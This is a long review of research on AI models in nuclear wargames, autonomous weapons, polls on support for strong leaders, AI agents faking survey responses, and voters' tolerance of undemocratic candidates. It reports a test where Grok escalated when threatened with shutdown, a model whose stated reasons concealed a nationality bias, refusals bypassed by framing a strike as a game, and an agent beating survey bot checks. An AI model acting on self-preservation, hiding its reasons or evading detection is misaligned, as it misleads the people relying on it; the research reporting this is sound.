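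A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a country should do in 76 crises written by experts. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8–22%, depending on the model.

Some of the contrast with Payne's 95% arises because he counted games instead of individual answers. Games in his tournament averaged about 16 turns, or 32 moves between the two sides. If each move had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 48% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the rules, scenarios and models.

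### Comparing models with human experts

None of this shows that AI would give worse advice than people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared the decisions of 214 national security experts, who played in teams, with those of AI models in the same roles during a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' decisions were broadly similar to the experts' but could be more aggressive, depending on the model and its instructions. They were also much the same whether the model was told that its team consisted of pacifists or of aggressive sociopaths, so the models were poor substitutes for a real team. The game had no nuclear options, and the models are now old.

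People often hold back in wargames, so the fact that nobody dies in a game cannot fully explain any recklessness in these experiments. Reid Pauly studied the records of American Cold War wargames in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found that the officials and officers who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They may have brought that reluctance with them from real life, or worried about how they would look to colleagues.

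A model may treat a game differently from a request for advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly about launching a nuclear strike, but took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A president asking a model for advice in a real crisis might therefore get a refusal, or a more cautious answer than it would give in a game. But armed forces might train such refusals out of the models they buy.

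The model's role also matters, because in Payne's games the model was the leader, while a real adviser gives options to someone who can reject them. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's main effect will be to help people think differently about escalation and bargaining. For example, a model could list defensive reasons for an enemy's troop movement that a frightened staff might overlook.

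But advice can also make a bad decision easier to defend. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and not in others. A leader who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one. The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States, though the difference may partly reflect the countries' real policies.

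Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use wargames run with language models for planning or crisis response unless there is evidence that they are safe and outsiders can audit it. That standard seems reasonable because the results change so much with the rules, the wording and the number of attempts.

### Tests with models from late 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's tournament with the models released in late 2026. The closest substitute is *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a blogger's set of informal tests that included Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models.

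In one test, the model could save 1,000 of its own country's civilians only by a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 cases when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. Its explanations never mentioned nationality and justified whichever choice it had made by citing proportionality or the laws of war. A leader reading one of these explanations could not have noticed the bias. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so results may differ even between models from the same company.

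In another test, Fitoussi gave five models a minor naval incident with no casualties, and all five chose a diplomatic protest every time. He then added that parliament would shut the AI down if it chose de-escalation again. Four of the models still almost always de-escalated, but Grok escalated in 299 of 300 cases. The scenario is artificial, and nobody has reported anything like it in military use. But an adviser should not have its own reasons to prefer a crisis, so the result suggests that armed forces should check whether a shutdown threat changes a model's advice before they rely on it.

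### When weapons act faster than people

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that today's AI could speed up escalation and give leaders more information than they can absorb. The danger is greater if AI can also fire weapons.

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with autonomous boats. One boat mistakes a fishing crew's flare for a missile launch and fires at the nearest enemy boat. The other side's boats detect an attack and fire back. Within a minute several boats have sunk, and each government has sensor records that show the other side shooting at it. The government whose boat made the mistake may work out what happened, but it has very little time and no easy way to prove this to its rival. This is an example of Fearon's problem of hidden information.

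In *Army of None* (2018), the security analyst Paul Scharre warns that autonomous weapons reacting to one another could produce a "flash war", much like the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9% that day before they recovered, all in well under an hour. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but no one has the authority to stop a battle between two countries.

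Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran a wargame with human players for RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in the Pacific, and both sides had autonomous weapons. The speed of these weapons led to escalation the players had not intended. It was only one game, and its designers had to guess how future weapons would behave.

Automated weapons have already made fatal mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile systems misidentified a British jet and a US Navy jet as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The crews had little time to check whether the computer was right. The mistakes did not cause a crisis because the victims were on the same side, but shooting down an Iranian jet might have caused one.

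People also make such mistakes, especially when they are afraid. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They believed it was diving to attack, although their ship's computer showed it climbing. A better machine might have prevented the attack. Autonomous weapons could also wait longer before firing, because an uncrewed boat can be hit first without anyone dying. Whether they make accidents more or less likely depends on their instructions. Boats that need a person's approval to fire could be safer than frightened sailors, but boats that return fire automatically could be far more dangerous.

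Armed forces have a strong reason to let weapons fire without human approval. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs the operator's permission cannot fire without that link. Even if two rival governments would both prefer to keep people in control, each may fear losing if the other does not.

The Pentagon plans to unite its drone programmes under an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). A single command could apply the same safety rules to every programme, but it could also get drones into service sooner.

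International rules will take longer. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

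Any such rules will be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. Rules could still help governments that want to avoid accidents. Such governments might agree, for example, to keep their autonomous boats a certain distance apart, which each side could check by radar.

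Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them. These promises do not prevent a clash between conventional drones from escalating until leaders consider nuclear weapons.

### Wars with fewer soldiers to lose

Even a leader who gains from a war has to worry about casualties, because soldiers may refuse to fight and their families may turn against the government. Replacing soldiers with machines could weaken both restraints.

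The war in Ukraine shows that a dictator can keep fighting despite heavy casualties, but still has to worry about recruitment and unrest. Western governments estimate that Russia has had more than a million soldiers killed or wounded, and Vladimir Putin has kept fighting. But when he called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country, and the government has since relied heavily on large payments to attract volunteers. An army of machines would spare a ruler that expense and the risk of unrest. Drones have not done this for Russia so far, since huge numbers of soldiers still die even though both sides use drones heavily.

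Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) suggests that drones can also keep a crisis small. He gave groups of national security professionals a crisis in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone responded with less force, since they had no dead crew to avenge.

A real crisis followed this pattern in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off. He said the strikes would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, and that having someone on board would have made a big difference.

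Lin-Greenberg's games start after a government has sent the aircraft. He accepts that drones may make governments more willing to begin risky missions, because no pilot is at risk. The extra missions could offset the lower risk of escalation when the aircraft lost is a drone. If drones made a country fly six times as many missions over its rival's territory, and each loss was a third as likely to cause a clash, the number of clashes would double. Nobody has good estimates of either number for a real rivalry.

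His result also concerns the side that loses the drone. If a drone kills 50 soldiers, their government has 50 deaths to avenge, whether or not the attacker had a pilot. Unmanned weapons should therefore limit escalation most when they are the targets, as surveillance drones and patrol boats often are, and much less when they carry out the attack. The players also knew, as in the AI wargames, that nobody would really die.

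### When one person decides

AI would most increase the danger of leaders fighting and escalating if it also removed the people who can tell a ruler not to fight. Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) examines how much such people matter by comparing how often different kinds of government started international conflicts after the Second World War. Her data cover threats and minor clashes as well as wars.

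Dictatorships run by a civilian party whose senior members could restrain or remove the leader, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, were no more likely to start conflicts than democracies. Military juntas started more conflicts, which Weeks attributes to officers' greater faith in force. Dictators with no colleagues strong enough to restrain them, such as Saddam Hussein, were also more aggressive.

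A leader who expects to stay in power after a defeat can take greater risks, and that expectation can depend on whether he has powerful colleagues. Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, and fellow officers removed its leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, within days of the surrender to Britain. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost the war badly, and stayed in power for another 12 years.

If AI let a ruler do without generals and party officials, a Soviet-style government could become more like Saddam's. China is the most important case. After Mao's death, the Communist Party's senior leaders shared power to some extent, but Xi Jinping has since taken much more for himself. AI that watched or replaced the remaining officials could weaken whatever restraint they still place on him. A democracy's leaders could also become less restrained if a small group used AI to seize power.

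Weeks's findings do not prove that this would lead to more wars. Part of her explanation is that people who win absolute power tend to be unusually ready to use violence. Giving the same power to a cautious leader might not make that leader aggressive. But the people most likely to use AI to seize absolute power may well resemble the leaders in her data.

Saddam had no equals in his government, but he constantly had to guard against coups, and fear of losing power can push a dictator towards war. AI that protected a ruler from plots could remove this motive, but it could also remove the colleagues who might object to a war. Past dictators offer little evidence about which effect would be larger, because few have been both unrestrained and safe. Nuclear weapons would still deter such a ruler from attacking the countries that have them, so the danger would fall mainly on weaker neighbours,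 as it did on Kuwait.

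## What polls about a strong leader measure

Many people tell pollsters that they would like a leader with few restraints. The usual evidence comes from the strong-leader question, which is about having "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Academic researchers have asked it in dozens of countries since the 1990s, and newspapers often report agreement as support for dictatorship.

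### The case that the demand is real

The political scientists Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk made the best-known version of the argument in *The Danger of Deconsolidation* (2016). The share of Americans who approved of such a leader rose from 24% in 1995 to 32% in 2011. Young people also seemed less attached to democracy. Asked to rate from 1 to 10 how important it was to live in a democracy, about 72% of Americans born before the Second World War chose 10, compared with about 30% of those born since 1980.

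Critics replied that counting only the 10s treats a 9 the same as a 1, and that the generations' average scores were much closer. Young people may also come to value democracy more as they get older. In Britain in 2009, only about 65% of millennials called democracy a good way to govern, compared with over 80% of older generations. By 2022 nearly 90% of millennials did, according to Duffy and Morini (2025) in *Do Gen Z really want a dictatorship?* Even so, few scholars doubted that democracy had a problem, though they disagreed over how deep it went, according to Wike and Fetterolf (2018) in *Liberal Democracy's Crisis of Confidence*.

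More recent surveys also find substantial support for authoritarian government. In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked people in 24 countries about rule by a strong leader without interference from parliament or the courts, and about rule by the army. In the median country, 31% said at least one of these systems would be a good way to govern. Support ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India, according to Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). In Britain, it was 47% among people with below-median incomes and 27% among the rest. Pew interviewed most of these people by telephone or face to face, so fake online respondents cannot explain the results.

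*Pro-Democratic, but Not Anti-Authoritarian?* (Jones and Cowan, 2025) compares people's answers to the strong-leader question with their answers about "having a democratic political system". In surveys from 2017 to 2022, 44% called both systems good, 42% approved only of democracy and 7% only of the strong leader. About half of respondents therefore approved of a strong leader, but roughly six in seven of those also approved of democracy.

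The share of people who approve of both democracy and a strong leader has grown from about 30% in the mid-1990s, while the share who approve only of democracy has shrunk from around 60%. Some of these surveys took place in dictatorships, where fear may affect the answers. But the share who approve of both is large in freer places too, at 32% in Europe and 30% in the United States.

### Five polls of young Britons

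In January 2025 the British broadcaster Channel 4 published a poll in which 52% of people aged 13 to 27 agreed that the UK would be better off under a strong leader of this kind. The *Daily Mail* reported that more than half of Gen Z wanted a dictator. Duffy and Morini, who work at King's College London, compared the result with four other surveys:

| Survey | Ages | How it found respondents | Share in favour of a strong leader |
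|---|---|---|---|
| Onward / JL Partners, 2022 | 18–34 | Opt-in panel | 61% |
| Channel 4, 2024 | 13–27 | Opt-in panel | 52% |
| World Values Survey, 2022 | 18–26 | Random addresses | 27% |
| FGS Global, 2024 | 18–34 | Opt-in panel | 20% |
| British Election Study, 2024 | 18–28 | Opt-in panel | 13% |

An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer online surveys, usually for small payments. Four of the five polls used much the same wording, but FGS Global made people choose between a strong leader and democracy.

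Differences in timing, interviewing and age range don't explain the gap. The British Election Study ran its survey within weeks of Channel 4's, so opinion had little time to change. Both surveys were online, so respondents had no interviewer to impress. Channel 4 included younger teenagers, but when Duffy and Morini surveyed the same age range, the younger respondents answered much like the older ones.

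Part of the variation comes from the answers each survey offers. The British Election Study lets people choose "neither agree nor disagree" or "don't know", and 30% of its young respondents did. The World Values Survey has no middle option, and only 4% of its young respondents volunteered that they did not know. If about half of the undecided respondents in the British Election Study had chosen the strong leader when pressed, its result would have been close to 27%. The two academic surveys could therefore have measured the same opinions. This does not explain Channel 4's 52%, because its poll probably had a middle option too.

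### The King's College London experiment

Duffy and Morini suspected that many people agree as soon as they read "strong leader" and give little attention to the rest. The question combines two claims, and someone can want a strong leader but oppose abolishing elections. People hurrying through a survey for a small payment are especially likely to miss the second claim.

To test this, the researchers surveyed 2,032 people aged 13 to 27 through an ordinary opt-in panel in February 2025. They divided them at random into three groups, each of which saw a different version of the statement:

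| Version | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 4's wording | 39% | 23% | 31% |
| The same words, with the part about parliament and elections in bold capitals | 28% | 32% | 34% |
| "Dictator" in place of "strong leader" | 22% | 24% | 47% |

The capitals reduced agreement by 11 points even though the wording stayed the same, which supports the idea that some people had skipped the second half. But disagreement rose by only three points, and most of the change was towards the middle answer, so many of these people may have had no firm view about parliament and elections once they noticed the mention of them.

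Even when another poll used Channel 4's exact wording, 39% agreed, compared with 52% in Channel 4's poll. The two polls covered the same ages and used similar panels, and nobody has explained the difference. Results from similar opt-in polls can evidently differ widely.

Duffy and Morini then asked everyone who had agreed with any version whether the leader should face no checks or control by members of parliament (MPs), and whether the leader should be able to avoid holding national elections at all. Of those who had agreed with Channel 4's wording, 61% said MPs should be able to check the leader. Across the three versions, 52% of those who agreed said the leader should hold elections.

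Their written explanations were mostly about getting things done. One wrote, "Need someone with backbone." Another, who was confused by the question, wrote, "I think we should have elections, but parliament is a scam to me."

The headline of King's College London's *Just 6% of Gen Z* (2025) comes from combining these answers. About half the sample (1,003 people) saw the "dictator" version, and 22% of them, roughly 220 people, agreed with it. Of those, 44%, or about 97 people, also wanted no checks by MPs. About 60 of these 97 also said that the dictator should be able to avoid elections, which is 6% of the 1,003.

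### Is 6% too low?

Duffy and Morini put the follow-up questions only to people who had already agreed, so the answers could lower the figure but not raise it. Some of the other 78% may have disliked the word "dictator" but been willing to accept a leader who ignored MPs and cancelled elections.

The follow-up questions also repeated people's answers to them and asked whether they really meant that there should be no checks, "or not". Duffy and Morini acknowledge that respondents may have felt challenged. Someone who did want an unchecked leader might have switched to a more respectable answer.

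The definition is also strict, because it leaves out people who want to keep elections. Most of today's dictatorships hold elections, and Viktor Orbán held them in Hungary while his government weakened the courts and the press. The 6% would not include a young Briton who wanted a leader like Orbán, one who held elections but was free of control by MPs.

The figure could also be too high. "Yes" was the authoritarian answer to both follow-up questions, so anyone who clicked "yes" to everything would count as a supporter of dictatorship. In an opt-in survey of American adults, 10% of those who said they were under 30 answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about rare experiences, according to Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*. If even a few of the 60 people in the King's survey answered this way, the true figure would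 be lower.

A more stable estimate comes from leaving out the question about elections and counting everyone who agreed with the statement and wanted no checks by MPs:

| Version | Agreed | Share of those who wanted no checks by MPs | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 4's wording | 39% | 33% | 13% |
| Bold capitals | 28% | 37% | 10% |
| "Dictator" | 22% | 44% | 10% |

Agreement varied by 17 points across the three versions, but the share of people who both agreed and wanted an unchecked leader varied by only about three points. The clearer versions seem mostly to have reduced agreement among people who did not want such a leader. About one in ten young people on this panel said they wanted one, and a little over half that number would also give up elections.

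### Careless and invented answers

Opt-in panels have a particular problem with fraud. In December 2023 *The Economist* published a poll by the company YouGov in which one in five young Americans agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Mercer, Kennedy and Keeter (2024), in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, describe how Pew repeated the question, with the same wording, in a survey of 5,140 adults whom it had recruited through randomly chosen home addresses. Only 3% of the young people in that survey agreed, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science*

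In another opt-in survey, 12% of respondents who said they were under 30 claimed to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Some people answer for fun. Others create several accounts and rush through surveys for the money, and they often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because they think it will get them past the opening questions. What looks like a computer program is often a person abroad with poor English who wants to be paid, according to Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*

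A small number of bogus answers can swamp a rare opinion, for the same reason that a fairly accurate surveillance system flags mostly harmless people. If *t* is the true share of people who agree, *b* is the share of respondents who are bogus, and *a* is the share of bogus respondents who agree, the poll will report:

(1 − *b*) × *t* + *b* × *a*

If 20% of respondents are bogus and 90% of those agree with whatever they see, an opinion that 3% of people really hold will appear to have 20% support, nearly seven times the true figure. An opinion that 27% really hold will appear to have 40% support, about one and a half times the true figure. These rates are invented, but they happen to reproduce both the Holocaust result and the gap between the World Values Survey and the King's panel.

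About 40% of the respondents would have to be bogus to turn 27% into Channel 4's 52%. That is possible, since YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, told Undark that the company should have excluded about half of the under-30s in the Holocaust poll. YouGov had relaxed its standards to find enough young people and has since tightened them.

Pew tested ways of removing such respondents in a survey of 11,114 people in November 2024. It asked about things that almost nobody could truthfully claim, such as visiting the International Space Station (10% said they had) or using Fizzypress, a social network that Pew made up (6%). 18% of respondents failed at least one of four such questions. Removing them almost eliminated the people who said "yes" to everything. But keeping only people Pew could find in voter records made the data worse, because it mainly removed honest people who did not want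 to give their names.

Opt-in polls can be at least as accurate as random samples. The British Election Study also used an opt-in panel, run by YouGov, and produced the lowest figure of the five. Duffy and Morini suggest that its respondents took more care because they knew they were part of an important academic study, and many had taken part before. Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, notes that opt-in polls were more accurate than random samples in the 2020 American presidential election. Opt-in polls are least reliable for unusual opinions and for groups that fraudsters pretend to belong to, and a poll about young people's support for dictatorship involves both.

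### Do people hide their real views?

Polls could also understate support for a strong leader, because people may be embarrassed to criticise democracy in front of an interviewer and might be more honest when they fill in a survey alone. In *Survey Mode and Satisfaction with Democracy*, Ejaz and Thornton (2025) found that satisfaction with democracy in the United States was 13 percentage points lower among people who answered online than among those interviewed face to face. This is weak evidence of a hidden wish for autocracy, since people can be dissatisfied with a democracy because it is not democratic enough.

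Magalhães and Aarslew (2025), in *Survey measures of democratic attitudes and social desirability bias*, tested more directly whether people hide support for a strong leader from interviewers. In Britain and Finland, the European Social Survey interviewed one sample face to face and had a similar sample complete the questions alone. Both samples rated how acceptable it would be to have a strong leader who was above the law, from 0 to 10. Those who answered alone were less accepting, by about one point in Finland and a quarter of a point in Britain. They should have been more accepting if people were hiding such views from interviewers.

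The British respondents who answered alone also rated the importance of democracy slightly lower. Magalhães and Aarslew suggest that people tend to answer more positively when an interviewer asks the questions, whatever the subject. This may have inflated the group in Jones and Cowan's study that approves of both systems, since people inclined to answer positively would call both good. But the effects in Britain and Finland were small and seem unlikely to explain a group of 44%.

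Magalhães and Aarslew also ran a list experiment in Portugal, a method that estimates support for a sensitive statement without anyone revealing their own answer to it. One group sees a list of harmless statements and says how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group does the same with the sensitive statement added to the list. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, estimated support for the sensitive statement is about 30%. The statement in this experiment was that the government should be able to ignore court rulings it regards as politically biased. Estimated support was about three percentage points lower than the share who agreed when asked directly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

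The Portuguese experiment had only 379 respondents, so it could have missed a few per cent of people who hid their views. Magalhães and Aarslew also cite a list experiment in Honduras that found slightly more support for authoritarian rule than a direct question did. The evidence from Europe suggests that embarrassment is a smaller problem than careless answers, but it may not apply elsewhere, especially in countries where giving the wrong answer is dangerous.

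Surveys also miss people who refuse to take part. Rivers says a good response rate for a randomised poll is now about 2%, though Pew received around 4,000 replies when it wrote to 13,500 random addresses. He adds that pollsters underestimated Donald Trump's support in 2016 and 2020 because too few of Trump's voters answered. If people who distrust institutions avoid pollsters and also want a strong leader, even a careful random sample will underestimate support for such a leader.

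### AI that answers surveys

The 2025 paper *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* raised a newer worry, that AI could fake survey responses. In it, the political scientist Sean Westwood describes building an AI agent that could complete a survey as an invented person. The agent passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless people and simple programs. It also handled logic puzzles and questions meant to expose machines by asking for something most humans could not do.

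Such an agent would be harder to notice than someone who says "yes" to everything, because it could give a plausible young Briton's answer to the strong-leader question and answer every later question consistently. Its owner could also tell it to favour one side. A few fake respondents could change who appears to be winning a close race. Just 11 would be enough to reverse the order in an election poll of 1,000 people divided 505 to 495. But it would take a very large operation to make a minority opinion look like a majority one. Moving the strong-leader result from 27% to 52% would take more than 500 fakes.

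Westwood showed that an agent could do this, but did not show that many were doing it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he mixes up three things: people who use AI to help them answer, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that join a panel and stay in it undetected. The last is much harder because panels such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep long-term records of each member, check their devices and look for unusual patterns across surveys. An agent would have to build up a convincing history as well as pass one test. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

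Prolific also developed a tool to detect AI and paid for a study of 13 companies that supply survey respondents. In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. It then flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies, but around 16% of 400 from the thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts more than from modern AI.

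Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outside researchers examine the tool. The study also used people with a record of reliable answers, so its results may not apply to cheaper samples. A tool that catches today's ordinary chatbots could still miss an agent built to evade it.

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports a study in which 34% of people on a major survey platform said they had used language models for questions that required a written answer. This matters more for written explanations, like those in the King's experiment, than for tick-box questions, because researchers rely on the explanations to learn what people meant by the box they ticked. The paper also finds that patterns across all of a person's answers can reveal AI use, so researchers don't have to judge each answer separately.

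The problem seems to be getting worse. Dimock (2026) wrote in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, published in October 2026, that fake respondents, including groups of AI-operated accounts, had become more sophisticated and harder to remove. AI agents are unlikely to explain Channel 4's result from May 2024, when they were far less capable, but a similar poll today would be harder to check.

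Some companies have replaced respondents with AI models that simulate them. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that these simulated people tend to exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal. If young and old people differ modestly in their support for a dictator, a simulated poll could easily make it look as though almost a whole generation wants one.

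### Who wants a dictatorship, and who wants both

A minority still puts a strong leader ahead of democracy in better surveys with blunter questions. In mid-2025 a team led by Garen Wintemute surveyed 8,248 American adults. Petrova (2026), in *Millions of Americans favor strong leaders over democracy*, reports that 15% agreed strongly or very strongly that having a strong leader was more important than having a democracy. Nearly 12% wanted to suspend Congress for a few years so that a strong leader could clean up the politicians' mess. These statements are harder to misread than the usual question because the first makes people rank a strong leader against democracy and the second describes something a leader would do.

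Yet 88% of the same people said it was very or extremely important for the United States to remain a democracy. Since 88% and 15% add up to 103%, at least 3% of respondents must have given both answers. That is at least a fifth of those who ranked a strong leader above democracy.

The much larger group that approves of both systems seems to contain people with quite different ideas. Some may simply want an effective prime minister. Duffy and Morini cite an experiment in which people who had endorsed a strong leader then judged descriptions of individual politicians. They still tended to prefer those who would compromise and respect the courts, parliament and future elections.

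Others understand democracy differently. Welzel and Kirsch (2017), in *Democracy Misunderstood*, argue that where support for democracy coexists with authoritarian rule, many people understand the word in authoritarian ways. Someone who thinks democracy means that the people obey a ruler who looks after them can approve of both systems without contradiction. Jones and Cowan found that people who knew less about democracy, and people who highly valued order and obedience, were more likely to approve of both.

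The wording also affects how many people approve of both democracy and a strong leader. Pew described democracy as a system in which elected representatives decide what becomes law, and the strong leader as one free of interference from parliament or the courts. Good Authority's *Autocracy or democracy?* (2025) reports that only 23% approved of both as described. Pew surveyed a different set of countries, which may explain part of the difference from 44%. But in an experiment by Jones and Cowan, people who first read short definitions of democracy and autocracy were less likely to approve of both, so at least some of the overlap comes from confusion about the terms.

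Few people bring up dictatorship unprompted. When Pew asked people in 24 countries what would improve democracy in their country, no more than 1% in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. This evidence is limited because supporters of authoritarian systems were less likely to suggest anything in about half of the countries. But if the public were impatient for a dictator, more people would probably have mentioned it.

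People who approve of both systems can still make authoritarian drift easier. According to PoliSciData, Jones and Cowan found that these people were more open to the weakening of democratic institutions. They might not see a leader who ignores the courts as a threat to democracy, so the leader would not have to persuade them to reject it.

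## Whether voters ask for authoritarian rule or are led into it

*Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik, 2019) attributes about four in five democratic breakdowns since the 2000s to elected leaders who took too much power. These leaders usually work slowly, so voters get several chances to remove them. Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary for two terms before Freedom House downgraded the country to "partly free" in 2019.

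Political scientists disagree about why voters let these chances pass. Milan Svolik, of Yale, thinks many voters notice what the leader is doing but care more about their party or its policies. Larry Bartels, of Vanderbilt, blames politicians for weakening democracy when the public hasn't asked them to. Alia Braley and colleagues suggest that voters tolerate rule-breaking by their own side because they expect the other side to break the rules first.

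### What an undemocratic act costs a candidate

*Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) reports a 2018 experiment in which 1,691 American voters each made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. A computer randomly assigned each candidate's age, job, party, policies and other traits. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as wanting fewer polling stations in areas that support the other party, or saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party. Their opponents had done something harmless, like serving on the committee that sets the legislature's timetable. Because the positions were assigned at random, the difference in votes shows how much support a candidate loses by taking an undemocratic one.

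| Type of contest | Votes lost by the undemocratic candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All contests | 11.7 |
| Both candidates from the same party | 13.3 |
| Candidates from different parties | 10.4 |
| Party and policies matched as in real elections | 3.5 |

The average candidate's vote share fell from 50% to 38.3%, a loss of nearly a quarter of their supporters. But many of these contests were unrealistic because positions were assigned at random, so a Democrat could oppose immigration and a Republican could want higher taxes. When a typical Republican faced a typical Democrat, the candidate lost only 3.5 points. That would turn a tie into a clear defeat, but it would hardly matter in a district where one party usually wins 60% of the vote.

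Only about 13% of voters who supported their own party's candidate switched to the other party when that candidate took the undemocratic position. Voters were much harsher on undemocratic candidates from the other party.

Ignorance does not explain this, because the vast majority of the same people had recognised these practices as undemocratic when they rated them one to three weeks earlier. They also punished candidates more for having extramarital affairs or underpaying taxes than for violating democratic principles.

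Graham and Svolik explain the pattern with a simple model. With only one policy issue, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate is:

−*α*(*x* − *y*)² − *δM*

Here *x* is the policy the voter wants, *y* is the candidate's policy and *α* is how much the voter cares about the issue. *M* is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 otherwise, and *δ* is how much the voter cares about democracy.

Suppose policies run from 0 to 10, the candidates stand at 3 and 7, *α* is 1 and *δ* is 8. If both candidates are democratic, everyone above 5 prefers the one at 7. If that candidate becomes undemocratic, voters between 5 and 6 leave. If the candidates instead stand at 1 and 9 and the one at 9 becomes undemocratic, only voters between 5 and 5.5 leave, because the alternative is further from what they want. Polarisation can therefore protect an undemocratic leader even if voters care as much about democracy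 as before.

Svolik found a similar trade-off in Venezuela in 2016. He offered voters a choice between a left-wing candidate who would keep the country's biased electoral commission and a right-wing one who would make it independent. A narrow majority chose reform, but most left-wing voters did not.

These experiments may overstate how much voters punish real candidates, because an invented candidate is easy to abandon. Graham says in Grossmann (2020), *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding?*, that people's real political attachments are often much deeper than any they could form to text on a screen. But Huang, Lovett and Helmke found that voters became less willing to put party ahead of democracy when the ballot included several races, as real American ballots usually do.

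Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. The night before a 2017 vote for Montana's seat in Congress, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare those votes with the ones cast in the same precincts the next day. Voters punished Gianforte only in politically moderate precincts, while those in strongly partisan ones stayed loyal to their party. Graham accepts that the assault was less clearly undemocratic than the positions in the experiment.

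### Who punishes least in Europe

Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues ran similar experiments in Estonia, Germany, Poland, Serbia, Spain, Sweden and Ukraine for *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (2023). Taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's support by 7.8 points on average, ranging from about 6 or 7 in Spain and Ukraine to 10 in Sweden.

The differences within countries were larger. Supporters of the nationalist or far right, such as Alternative for Germany and the Sweden Democrats, punished most violations at 50–70% of the rate of mainstream voters at most. People who did not vote were about as lenient, except in Serbia and Ukraine. Svolik and colleagues suggest that non-voters in those two countries may be rejecting unfair elections, while many elsewhere have lost faith in democracy itself. When non-voters return to the polls, they often choose the far right.

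The results only partly support the defence that right-wing voters dislike liberal rules about minorities and foreign-funded charities but still want fair elections. These voters were especially lenient towards candidates who wanted to ban foreign funding for critical charities. But they also punished candidates less for steering public money to loyal districts and for encouraging supporters to violently disrupt opponents' rallies.

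An ordinary poll would not have shown most of this. When Svolik and colleagues asked how important it was to live in a democracy, right-wing voters rated it only 3–9% lower than everyone else did.

Even the most lenient of these groups punished candidates a little for undemocratic positions. Svolik and colleagues conclude that Europeans who vote for such candidates do so despite the candidates' authoritarian tendencies.

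### Does democracy erode from the top?

Bartels (2025) argues in *The populist phantom* that commentators mistake the success of populist parties for a change in public opinion. The average vote for right-wing populist parties in Europe has risen by less than half a percentage point a year since the turn of the century. Over the same period, Europeans have become substantially more favourable to immigrants. Western opinion on most typical populist issues has been fairly stable for decades.

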